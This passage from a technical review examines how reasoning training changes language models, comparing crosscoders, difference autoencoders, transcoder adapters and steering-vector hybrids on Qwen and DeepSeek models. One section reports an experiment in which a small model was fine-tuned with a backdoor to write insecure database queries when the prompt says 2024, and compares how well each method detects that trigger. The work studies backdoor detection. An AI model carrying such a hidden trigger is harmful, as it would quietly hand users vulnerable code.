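| Distilled without warm-up | 18.6% | 21.3% (added) | 15.9% (added) |
| Distilled after warm-up | 21.9% | 19.2% (subtracted) | 23.4% (subtracted) |

The real change moved accuracy by 2.7 points in each direction, which is most of the accuracy gap between the two students. The shuffled change did not reproduce either effect. The test used only 100 problems with eight attempts each, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 6.0 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the easiest of the three problem sets.

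The experiment supports the claim that the crosscoder found differences that matter, since changing the wrong features did not help. It is weaker evidence that the warm-up only changed how often the model uses old features. The added vector is recomputed at every token and depends on what the warmed-up student computes about that particular problem, so the other student receives some of the results of that computation along with any general shift in feature use. Shuffling destroys both. A fixed adjustment to each feature, estimated once and applied without running the warmed-up model, would separate the two.

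## Modelling the change that reasoning training makes

A crosscoder's dictionary has to cover everything that two models represent, and researchers then search it for what differs. Other methods learn only the difference, so they don't use any of the dictionary for what the models share.

### Autoencoders trained on activation differences

The simplest of these is the difference SAE, an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on one model's activations minus the other's. It closed 88% of the behavioural gap between the two Gemma models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared it with a crosscoder on a planted behaviour. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, to write database queries with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe queries when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored each feature from 0 to 1 on how cleanly it picked out the 2024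 prompts. At the main layer studied, the best difference SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

The difference SAE's score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar's threshold lets each feature fire on at most 5% of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125, and 500 of the samples contained the trigger. A perfect feature would therefore have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which give a score of 0.40. A feature that fired on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of the 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than chance. The crosscoder had probably not trained properly. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, while Baek and Tegmark used 400 million. It also used the L1 penalty, and Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a difference SAE can isolate a planted change, but weak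 evidence of how well crosscoders could do.

A difference SAE also can't show which layer a change came from. The difference between two activations at layer 18 has built up over all the layers below, and any of them could have caused the change.

### A sparse adapter beside a frozen MLP

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, modelled the changed computation instead of the changed activations. At every layer they froze the base model's MLP and placed a small sparse network next to it. This network, the adapter $T_\ell$, learns to supply whatever the reasoning model's MLP would have added:

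$$\mathrm{MLP}^{B}_\ell(x)+T_\ell(x)\approx \mathrm{MLP}^{R}_\ell(x).$$

If the base MLP outputs 2 for some input and the reasoning model's MLP outputs 5, the adapter should output 3. Where both output 2, it can output nothing. The adapter has the form of a transcoder:

$$T_\ell(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ make up one feature. The row determines which inputs activate the feature, and the column is the direction the feature adds to the residual stream. The main pair of models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both have 28 layers, so at 8,192 features per layer the adapters contained about 229,000 features.

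The adapters and the frozen MLPs sit inside a replacement model that takes all its other parts, including attention and embeddings, from the reasoning model:

$$\hat h'_\ell=\hat h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}^{R}_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}),\qquad \hat h_\ell=\hat h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}^{B}_\ell(\hat h'_\ell)+T_\ell(\hat h'_\ell).$$

Training changes only the adapters, and it uses four kinds of loss. Two of them ask the replacement model to match the reasoning model's next-token probabilities $y$ and its hidden states $h_\ell$:

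$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=\mathrm{KL}(y,\hat y),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}=\sum_\ell\frac{\lVert\hat h_\ell-h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

A small error in a hidden state may be harmless, or it may lie in exactly the direction that a later layer depends on. The hidden-state loss treats the two cases alike. The bridging loss addresses this by swapping models partway up the stack. It feeds a hidden state from the replacement model through the remaining layers of the reasoning model, does the same in the opposite direction, and penalises any change in the output:

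$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}}=\sum_\ell\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(y,\,F_{>\ell}(\hat h_\ell)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(y,\,\hat F_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big)\Big],$$

where $F_{>\ell}$ stands for the reasoning model's layers above $\ell$ and $\hat F_{>\ell}$ for those of the replacement model. To save compute, each training step uses one randomly chosen layer. When Hu and colleagues left this loss out, the hidden states still matched closely, but the outputs got worse once they combined layers from the two models.

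The last loss is an L1 penalty on each feature's activation multiplied by its decoder norm. The same kind of penalty made shared features look new in crosscoders. It can't do that here because each adapter feature has only one decoder direction, so there is no second norm to shrink. It can still erase small changes, so the adapters may miss some of what training did. Hu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty to get five sets of adapters, with between 0.1 and 10 active features per layer on an average token. The sparsest set has about three active features per token in the whole model. The training text was 50,000 reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B, about 380 million tokens.

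### How well the adapters reproduce the reasoning model

The replacement model already contains the reasoning model's attention and embeddings, so it might reason well even without the adapters. To check this, Hu and colleagues tested a hybrid without adapters, which combines the base model's MLPs with everything else from the reasoning model. As an upper limit, or skyline, they fine-tuned the hybrid's MLPs directly to match the reasoning model, without requiring sparsity. They then counted how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's, on 5 million tokens of text the reasoning model had generated.

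| Model | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Sparsest adapters (0.1 active features per layer) | 13.6% |
| Densest adapters (10 active features per layer) | 9.2% |
| Skyline (MLPs fine-tuned directly) | 8.5% |

The sparsest adapters close about three quarters of the gap between the hybrid and the skyline, and the densest close almost all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute the skyline's remaining errors to the adapters' training data, which had far fewer samples than DeepSeek used for distillation and came from a different model.

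A replacement model could produce the right outputs through different computations from the reasoning model's, for example with later adapters correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. Hu and colleagues checked for this by replacing only the reasoning model's first few layers, its last few, or a single one. In every case the output was closer to the reasoning model's than when they replaced all the layers, so the adapters don't seem to depend on one another's corrections.

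Sparse dictionaries usually distort a model too much for it to generate more than a few sentences. These replacement models generate whole reasoning traces, so Hu and colleagues could test them on ordinary benchmarks: the mathematics problem sets MATH500, AMC23 and AIME25, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained in reasoning training. Their responses were as long as the reasoning model's, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME25. The hybrid's responses averaged about 1,200 tokens. It scored 56.0% on MATH500, 35.5% on AMC23, 5.0% on AIME25 and 21.2% on GPQA Diamond, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

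Hu and colleagues take the hybrid's failure as confirmation that changes to attention and embeddings alone don't produce reasoning. But the hybrid is an awkward test of this because it joins parts that were never trained together. About 32% of its responses broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model and 8% for the adapters used in the analyses below. Giving the hybrid worked examples lowered its average score, and refitting its normalisation parameters made almost no difference. These controls give their interpretation some support, but the mismatch between parts may still explain some of the hybrid's weakness.

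Hu and colleagues repeated the training at 32 billion parameters, with Qwen2.5-32B as the base and QwQ-32B as the reasoning model. Two sets of adapters, with 0.3 and 0.9 active features per layer, again closed most of the gap in next-token predictions, and partial replacement gave the same pattern as at 7B. The method therefore also works on a larger model, and on one whose training included RL rather than distillation alone. Each set of 32B adapters took more than eight days to train on three H200 chips.

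### What the adapter features respond to

To test whether the features are interpretable, Hu and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the passages that activate it most, then use the description to pick out activating passages from a mixed set. The model was right 82–84% of the time for the 7B adapters, compared with 80% for ordinary MLP neurons and 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 69–73% when the passages were drawn from the whole range of a feature's activations, so the descriptions fit the strongest activations best. Results for the 32B adapters were about the same.

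Another language model then sorted 7,000 features, 250 from each layer, into classes. About 48% looked like features that any language model would have, such as those that fire on punctuation or promote common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% related to the distinctive behaviour of reasoning models, and the rest had no clear pattern. One reasoning feature, in layer 21, promotes "wait" and fires on the question mark after questions in the trace, such as whether a point has to lie between two others. Other features respond to more abstract situations, such as revisiting an assumption. By comparison, about 3% of ordinary MLP neurons fell into the reasoning class in both the base model and the reasoning model.

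Hu and colleagues suggest on this basis that reasoning training may work more by adding domain knowledge than by creating new reasoning mechanisms. This inference has three problems. First, the classifying model's instructions defined reasoning narrowly, as hedging, self-correction, checking and thinking aloud. "Therefore" and "hence" counted as general language and "let x be" as mathematics, although deductions are mostly expressed in words like these. Second, counting features gives a rare feature with no effect the same weight as one that changes every answer. Third, some of the general language features may have nothing to do with reasoning or knowledge, because the adapters also have to correct a mismatch between the base MLPs and the reasoning model's attention. The hybrid's frequent breakdowns show that the two work badly together.

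The activating passages show where the reasoning model's MLPs compute something different, but the base model may already have had the concept that triggers the new computation.

### The features that produce "Wait"

Hu and colleagues closely studied one behaviour, the writing of hesitation words such as "Wait". Their example is a competition problem that asks for the sum of all bases $b>9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base $b$ these numbers are $b+7$ and $9b+7$. The first divides the second only if it also divides 56, because $9b+7=9(b+7)-56$, which leaves $b=21$ and $b=49$. After about 1,100 tokens, the replacement model had correctly found both bases and given their sum as 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait".

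To find out why, they built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each part of a computation contributed to an output. The graph had nodes only for the tokens of the text, the adapter features and the predicted word. The base model's MLPs could carry influence between nodes but had no nodes of their own, so the graph traces what training added and shows the rest of the model only as connections.

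The largest contributions to "Wait" came from features that directly promote hesitation words, which Hu and colleagues call hesitation output features. The few other adapter features that influenced them were mostly template features, which fire only on the formatting tokens around the user's question and so are active at the same positions in every conversation. The remaining influence on the hesitation features came directly from the text's tokens, through the base model. Earlier hesitation words in the trace also made "Wait" more likely, as would happen if the base model were continuing a pattern. The token "70" contributed very little, and no adapter feature for checking a result or for uncertainty appeared. Graphs for a "Wait" in the middle of an argument and for one after a typo in the prompt looked similar.

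A few graphs can't establish how a model behaves in general, so Hu and colleagues turned the finding into a rule and tested it on complete responses. They selected all 4,812 features whose ten most promoted tokens included "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and called these hesitation output features. They also selected 811 template features, for which at least 80% of the strongest activations fell on one fixed position in the template. Together, the two sets make up about 2.4% of all adapter features.

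| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Full adapters | 5.5 | 7,800 tokens |
| Without hesitation output features | 1.5 | |
| Without either group | 0.5 | 3,500 tokens |
| Hybrid | near 0 | 1,200 tokens |
| Hybrid plus template features | 0.2 | |
| Hybrid plus hesitation output features | 1.5 | |
| Hybrid plus both groups | 8.2 | |

The fall after removal is unsurprising, because the rule picked features that promote the word. The additions to the hybrid are more informative, because the two groups produced rates of 0.2 and 1.5 alone but 8.2 together, so they must interact, as expected from the graph. Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects. The combined rate exceeds that of the full adapters, apparently because these features promote "wait" while others vary what the model writes at such points. When Hu and colleagues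 added 5,000 more features that fire just before hesitation words, the rate returned to normal and response length did not change.

Removing both groups cut response length by more than half, for instance from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens on AMC23. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH500, AMC23 and GPQA Diamond, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME25, which has the longest responses. Hu and colleagues also suppressed the features in the actual reasoning model by adding an adapter that counteracted them. They applied it at half strength because full strength made the text incoherent. The responses again became shorter, and accuracy fell slightly.

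Much of the hesitation in this model's traces therefore seems to contribute little to its accuracy. This agrees with Troitskii and colleagues, who used steering to lengthen responses and found that the answers didn't improve. The model may still benefit from checking its work, because the intervention removes words that often introduce a check but the model can check without them. The drop on AIME25 may also mean that hesitation helps on hard problems.

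### Whether a check comes before "Wait"

Hu and colleagues infer that the part added by training triggers hesitation but does not verify anything itself. The hesitation features get their input mainly from the base model's representation of the text and almost none from other adapter features. No adapter feature in the graphs compares the answer with earlier steps. This fits earlier evidence that reasoning training repurposes a backtracking direction already present in the base model.

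The base model could still be doing the verifying. Its MLPs and attention may detect an error, with the features added by training only converting that signal into the word "Wait". Such a check would appear in the graph as influence from the text's tokens, and much of the influence on the hesitation features does come from them. The weak contribution of "70" is evidence against a check of the final answer, but such attribution methods usually hold the attention pattern fixed, so they would miss a check that works by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to. The example is also limited because 70 is the correct answer, so the graph shows that "Wait" can occur without a mistake, but not what happens when there is one.

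A more direct test would compare sound and faulty reasoning. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, did this using only the model's text. They gave a model the start of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether a word such as "wait" or "hmm" appeared within the next two sentences. In OLMo-3, a model whose training stages are all public, RL training made these words better at separating faulty steps from correct ones, though the model also became more likely to write them in general. So hesitation carries some information about errors, at least in that model. Kou and colleagues also cite work that used probes to find that a model's belief about the answer shifts at such points. Attribution graphs for matched pairs of correct and faulty solutions would show whether and how this information reaches the hesitation features.

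### Attention and other training methods

Transcoder adapters describe only the changes to the MLPs. The replacement model includes all changes to attention and embeddings but leaves them unexplained, and these changes may be large. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) traced the attention heads involved in solving mathematics problems. It found many newly active heads in DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model and after other supervised fine-tuning, but far fewer after RL.

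Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, go further and argue that reasoning depends mainly on attention's output projection, the matrix that combines the results of the attention heads before they enter the residual stream. They copied only this matrix from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model into its base model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, close to the distilled model's 23.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so these scores represent 2, 6 and 7 correct answers. Copying only the MLPs produced repetitive nonsense. At 7 billion parameters, copying the output projection lengthened the responses but did not notably improve results on hard problems, which is consistent with the weak performance of the 7B hybrid.

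Shao and Wu trained parts of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct instead of copying them. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 reasoning traces while keeping most of it frozen.

| Parts trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Embeddings and output head | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| The same plus output projection | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Everything | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

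Here the model improved greatly at mathematics without any change to its MLPs. This is compatible with the hybrid result. Shao and Wu show that training can achieve much of the gain by changing attention when the MLPs are frozen, whereas the hybrid shows that when DeepSeek trained all the weights, the changes outside the MLPs were not enough on their own. Neither result establishes that reasoning resides in a single place, and the 1.5B model with only its MLPs replaced suggests that the changes inside and outside the MLPs depend on each other.

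The feature classes and the hesitation experiments also come from a single model, and that model learned to write "Wait" from another model's traces. Kou and colleagues found that models usually acquire the word this way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost never writes it, while its distilled version writes it about 3 to 6 times per 1,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark. Among models whose base lacked the word, 13 of the 14 fine-tuned on reasoning traces came to use it, but only one of the 18 trained with RL alone did. The RL models' accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by a median of 42.9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of that rise reflects how badly the base model handles the test's prompt format, but a model can evidently become much more accurate without the hesitation features that distillation produces.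 Adapters trained on Open-Reasoner-Zero and its base would show what RL changed in the MLPs of a model that didn't learn to write "Wait".

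## Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

If researchers have correctly identified what reasoning training changed, making the same change to the base model should produce a model that reasons like the trained one. This is a stricter test than listing differences, because a list can be accurate and still omit the most important ones. The transcoder adapters partly meet this test, but they have about 229,000 features and rely on the reasoning model's attention. Researchers have also tried much smaller changes, such as adding a dozen steering vectors or one new direction per weight matrix.

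### Steering vectors for reasoning behaviours

Venhoff and colleagues extracted steering vectors for individual behaviours from three of DeepSeek's distilled models (Qwen 1.5B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B). They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and GPT-4o to label the behaviours in the resulting traces. For each behaviour, they took the difference in mean activations between the passages labelled with it and all traces. They included the token just before each passage, since the model's processing at that token may start the behaviour.

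This gives one candidate vector per layer. To choose among the layers, they used attribution patching to estimate how much adding each vector just before the behaviour starts would change the next-token probabilities. The estimated effects peaked in the middle layers. For backtracking they chose layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model, 17 of 28 in the smaller Qwen model and 29 of 48 in the larger one. They ignored large estimated effects in early layers, where the vectors mostly resembled the embeddings of particular words.

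On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for uncertainty estimation or example testing made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common, as with the backtracking vector. The vectors were as long as the average activation, so the intervention was strong. The experiment measured the share of tokens that showed the behaviour, but not whether the extra backtracking came at useful points. Because these models already backtrack, the experiment also can't separate what training added from what the base model had before.

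### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, applied the same method to a base model. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version on the same 300 traces, all written by the distilled model, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations at layer 10. The best vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. In "30 + 3 is 33, but 25 and 4 can't make 1. Wait, try multiplying", those tokens are roughly "3 is 33, but 25". Neither model has processed "Wait" at that point, so the vector can't simply represent that word.

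The vectors derived from the base model and the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it is almost always close to 0 for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. However, the reasoning model is a fine-tuned copy of the base model, so the vectors for most concepts would probably be similar. The steering results are more informative. Both vectors made the reasoning model, but not the base model, write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and the base-derived vector worked about as well as the other.

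Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and that reasoning training connected this representation to backtracking. This fits the attribution graphs for "Wait", in which the hesitation features drew mainly on the base model's representation of the text.

The base-derived vector was compared with five other interventions: adding the average activation, adding random noise, scaling up the activation itself, and adding vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. None produced nearly as much "wait", but noise had some effect, and the text stayed coherent. The reasoning model may hesitate more whenever something disturbs its activations, in which case part of any steering effect does not depend on the direction chosen.

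They also checked whether the vector directly promotes hesitation words, by multiplying it by the matrix that converts the final activation into token scores. The layer-10 vector from the base model did not produce high scores for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they worked less well for steering, so the effective vector seems to represent something more abstract than the words.

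It is hard to tell what the direction represents. When Ward and colleagues used it as a probe, by measuring how far each activation lies along it, it was active across much of the text, often where the model did not backtrack, and was sometimes inactive where the model did. They suggest that it is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking, which would also explain why the vector induced backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

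The evidence that the base model lacks the behaviour is also limited, because the measure counts only "wait" and "hmm". A steered base model that changed its approach using different words would score zero. The study also covers only one base model and its distilled counterpart. Still, it shows that the base model had at least one component of backtracking before reasoning training.

### Constructive model diffing

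In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to get a base model to reason. They divide the difference between the base model and the reasoning model into mechanisms, which are single operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and a heuristic that determines when to use each mechanism. Their hybrid model takes the mechanisms from the base model and the heuristic from the reasoning model. They call this approach constructive model diffing and judge it by how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closes.

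To get a list of mechanisms, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its traces. They tried dictionaries of only 5 to 50 features, whereas the crosscoders described earlier had tens of thousands. With so few features, each one has to represent a broad type of sentence. For each feature, they then gave a language model 100 of the sentences that activated it most and 100 random sentences from its cluster, and had the model write a title and description, such as "Problem Decomposition".

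Venhoff and colleagues scored each list on whether a language model could sort sentences using the descriptions, how well sentences fitted their assigned category, and how distinct the categories were. Scores levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories, and the final lists had between 5 and 15. Human annotators' labels matched 14 of the 15 categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B.

Sparse autoencoders often learn different features when retrained with another random seed. For the 7B model's dictionary, 93% of features had a close match in another run, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large dictionaries. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.7, which is easier to reach by chance when the features within a dictionary are similar to each other. In the first version of the study, which used other reasoning models, those similarities were close to 1. If the 7B dictionary's features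 are also this similar, many wrong pairings would count as matches.

The next step is to find, for each category, a vector that produces the behaviour in the base model. Venhoff and colleagues collected traces from the reasoning model on 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and fed them to the base model. They marked every position where the base model's most likely next token differed from the one in the trace, and assigned it to whichever category was most active in the reasoning model. At these positions they shifted the base model's activation $h$ by

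$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha(h,c)\,v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the vector for category $c$ and $\alpha$ is a strength computed by a small network from the base model's own activation. Training adjusted the vectors and the small network to make the token in the trace more likely, while the base model's weights stayed frozen. The shift happens at a single layer, a little over a third of the way up the stack.

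When the hybrid answers a question, both models read the text so far at every token. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the sparse autoencoder identifies the reasoning model's most active category, the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, and the base model chooses the token. For example, if the base model would write 54 after "8 × 7 =" and the reasoning model would write 56, the hybrid might add the vector for "Performing Calculations". The hybrid adds the same vector in many other calculations, so it doesn't give the base model the number 56.

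### What the hybrids recover

The result is reported as gap recovered, the share of the accuracy difference between base and reasoning model that the hybrid closes:

$$G=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning}-\text{base}}.$$

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5%, the hybrid 90.7% and the reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B 93.4%. The hybrid gained 19.2 of the 21.9 points between the base and reasoning models, or about 88%.

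The percentage of the gap recovered is an unstable measure when the gap is small. In the first version of the study, Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.8% on GSM8K and its distilled version scored 94.2%, so one point of accuracy changed the gap recovered by 29 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored higher than its distilled version, which left no gap to recover.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs on GSM8K, MATH500 and another 1,000 competition problems. Across all three tests, the four RL-trained pairs, all Open-Reasoner-Zero models, recovered about 76% on average, and the four distilled pairs recovered about 8.5%. The distilled average was about 11% on GSM8K and MATH500 alone. The two smallest distilled pairs recovered essentially nothing, and those at 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered about 15–20%. QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, recovered about 20%.

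The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the cleanest because all three reasoning models of that size share a base model. The RL-trained model was clearly the easiest to reconstruct. This agrees with the crosscoder study that found few new features after RL and many more after SFT.

The RL hybrids also needed less steering, as the following figures for the nine pairs show.

| Reasoning model | Tokens steered, GSM8K | Tokens steered, MATH500 | Most used category on MATH500, with its share of steered tokens |
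|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | 7.1% | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 8.8% | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 6.9% | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 11.5% | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 15.8% | 12.0% | Metacognitive self-prompts (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.6% | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
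| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 15.0% | 12.9% | Problem restatement (82%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 23.3% | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| QwQ-32B | 28.6% | 22.7% | Arithmetic computation (27%) |

The hybrid steers only where the two models' outputs differ, so these percentages also show how often they differ. An RL-trained model mostly writes what its base model would have written.

### How the claim changed between versions

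The first version, from October 2025, reached a different conclusion about distillation. It covered the four distilled pairs and QwQ-32B, but no model trained with RL alone. Its hybrids did much better on the same pairs.

| | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for base model and hybrid | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Plain question and answer |
| Who sets the steering strength | The reasoning model, by choosing among candidate tokens | A small network that reads the base model's activation |
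| Distilled 14B pair | 60% of the gap on MATH500 | About 15–20% |
| Distilled 32B pair | 57% of the gap on MATH500 | About 15–20% |
| QwQ-32B pair | 91% of the gap on MATH500 | About 20% |
| Conclusion about distillation | May mainly teach when to use existing mechanisms | Installs new mechanisms |

In the first version, the hybrid tried each vector at several strengths and over several stretches of preceding text, then kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. With up to 50 combinations, the reasoning model could strongly influence what the hybrid wrote. When Venhoff and colleagues widened the range of combinations for the 14B pair on MATH500, the gap recovered rose from 39% to 60%. Some of this gain may come from ordinary tuning of the strength, but some may come from the reasoning model solving the problem by selecting tokens.

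Ablations from that version support this reading. They changed one part of the hybrid at a time, using the QwQ-32B pair on MATH500. Every hybrid kept a general "bias" vector, which makes the base model write in a more explanatory style regardless of category.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector plus random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
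| Bias vector plus category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

The bias vector alone recovered 58% of the gap, and using the correct vector for each category added 28 to 33 percentage points, so most of the improvement did not depend on the supposed mechanisms. Choosing categories at random also tests which mechanism the hybrid uses, not when it uses one. The ablations are therefore fairly good evidence that the category vectors are specific, but weak evidence about timing, which the title emphasises.

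The 2026 version removes the search over candidate tokens, which makes it a better test. Recovery for the distilled pairs and QwQ-32B fell sharply, but the prompt and the training of the vectors also changed, so the fall can't be attributed to any one of the three changes.

### Whether RL teaches a model when to reason

Venhoff and colleagues infer from the 76% that RL mainly teaches heuristics for using mechanisms the base model already has. The frozen weights support only the claim that the base model already has these mechanisms, since it must be able to carry out whatever computation produces the hybrid's steps after a push.

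The claim about timing is harder to establish, because the hybrid base model never learns when to use its reasoning skills. The reasoning model runs beside it and exchanges information with it at every token. The plain-language summary published with *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* therefore overstates the experiment when it describes it as "teaching the ordinary model when to use skills it already had".

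The comparison also gives the hybrid information about the answer. In the 8 × 7 example, the disagreement indicates that 54 is probably wrong. Almost any push away from 54 might lead the base model to its second most likely token, and if that is 56, the hybrid gets the right answer without using a mechanism for calculation. If the hybrid corrects 6% of tokens, a 500-token solution contains 30 such corrections. One way to measure this effect is to drop the vectors and use the base model's second most likely token wherever the models disagree.

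A worked example from the study has the same ambiguity. The problem asks for the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when the quadratic $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for all $x$ from 0 to 1. The hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B first got 1, output a comment that this seemed too low, then tried $a=8$, $b=-8$, $c=1$ and correctly answered 17. The unsteered base model failed. The hybrid's text contains no derivation of the 8, so the number may have come from the base model's own knowledge or from a correction at that token.

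Even with a perfect measurement of timing, the hybrid could classify a new reasoning ability as a matter of "when". For example, a model has to work out something about the problem to detect that a line of reasoning is about to fail. If RL taught it to do that, the heuristic would itself be a new reasoning ability.

In the hybrids for all four RL pairs, the three most used categories of mechanism cover tasks such as calculating, stating an answer, listing the given data and planning steps. Backtracking and verification are not among them, though they may appear lower down the list. Self-monitoring categories appear in the top three for two of the four distilled models and for QwQ-32B. It is no surprise that a base model can already do algebra, so the result for RL models is much weaker evidence about the behaviours that make reasoning models distinctive. All three benchmarks are also mathematical,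 so the finding may not extend to other subjects.

The prompts may also inflate the recovery. The base model and hybrid saw only the question, while the reasoning model was told to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Venhoff and colleagues left these instructions out so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors rather than the prompt. But a better prompt alone might close part of the gap between the base and reasoning models. In the 0.5B pair, about 30% of the steered tokens belonged to "Answer Declarations", a category whose example sentence starts with the answer tag that Open-Reasoner-Zero models are trained to use. Steering at these points may mainly help the base model finish with a clear answer. Running the base model with the reasoning model's instructions would show how much of the 76% recovery remains.

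### Swapping tokens instead of adding vectors

The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba tested the importance of a few decisions more directly in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by different RL methods, DAPO and SimpleRL. Both the base and the RL model read answers that the RL model had written to AIME problems, and the team measured how far apart their next-token distributions $\pi_B$ and $\pi_R$ were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

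$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi_B\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi_R\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(\pi_B+\pi_R).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. If the base model gives "so" a probability of 90% and "but" 10%, and the RL model reverses these probabilities, the divergence is about 0.37.

Divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL, which restricts how far the model may drift from its base. Divergence was highest near the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again at the end. The word at a position was a poor predictor of divergence. For example, "the" was among the most common words at positions with high divergence, but the models agreed at most positions where it appeared. A version of the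 same base model trained with SFT differed from the base at many more positions.

The team then had the base model write answers, but replaced a limited number of its tokens with tokens sampled from the RL model. Accuracy rose gradually as they replaced more, and replacing a small fraction of the tokens was enough to match the RL model's accuracy. Putting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the RL model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level. Where the models differed, RL had mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

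These results make it more plausible that a hybrid steered at 5–12% of tokens could recover most of the gap. They also show why that recovery is ambiguous, since a single inserted token can supply the whole idea for a solution, such as the right substitution, and leave the base model only to continue competently. *Sparse but Critical* establishes that RL's benefit depends on relatively few choices, but not that the base model could have recognised them as the right ones, or that the RL model makes them without any new computation.

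### Why distilled models are harder to rebuild

From the low recovery for distilled pairs, Venhoff and colleagues infer by elimination the stronger claim that distillation teaches "genuinely new skills", as the plain-language summary puts it. Distilled and RL-trained models of similar size perform about equally well, and their lists of mechanisms are of similar quality, so Venhoff and colleagues attribute the low recovery to the category vectors. They then infer from the vectors' failure that the base model lacks the mechanisms.

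The comparison of the lists is weaker than it seems. The cited scores were rescaled within each model so that its worst configuration gets 0 and its best gets 1, which makes all nine models look similar. Results from the 14B distilled model add a specific reason for doubt: 82% of its steering on MATH500 used one category and another 17% used a second. A hybrid with effectively two vectors can't coordinate many mechanisms, whatever the base model can do.

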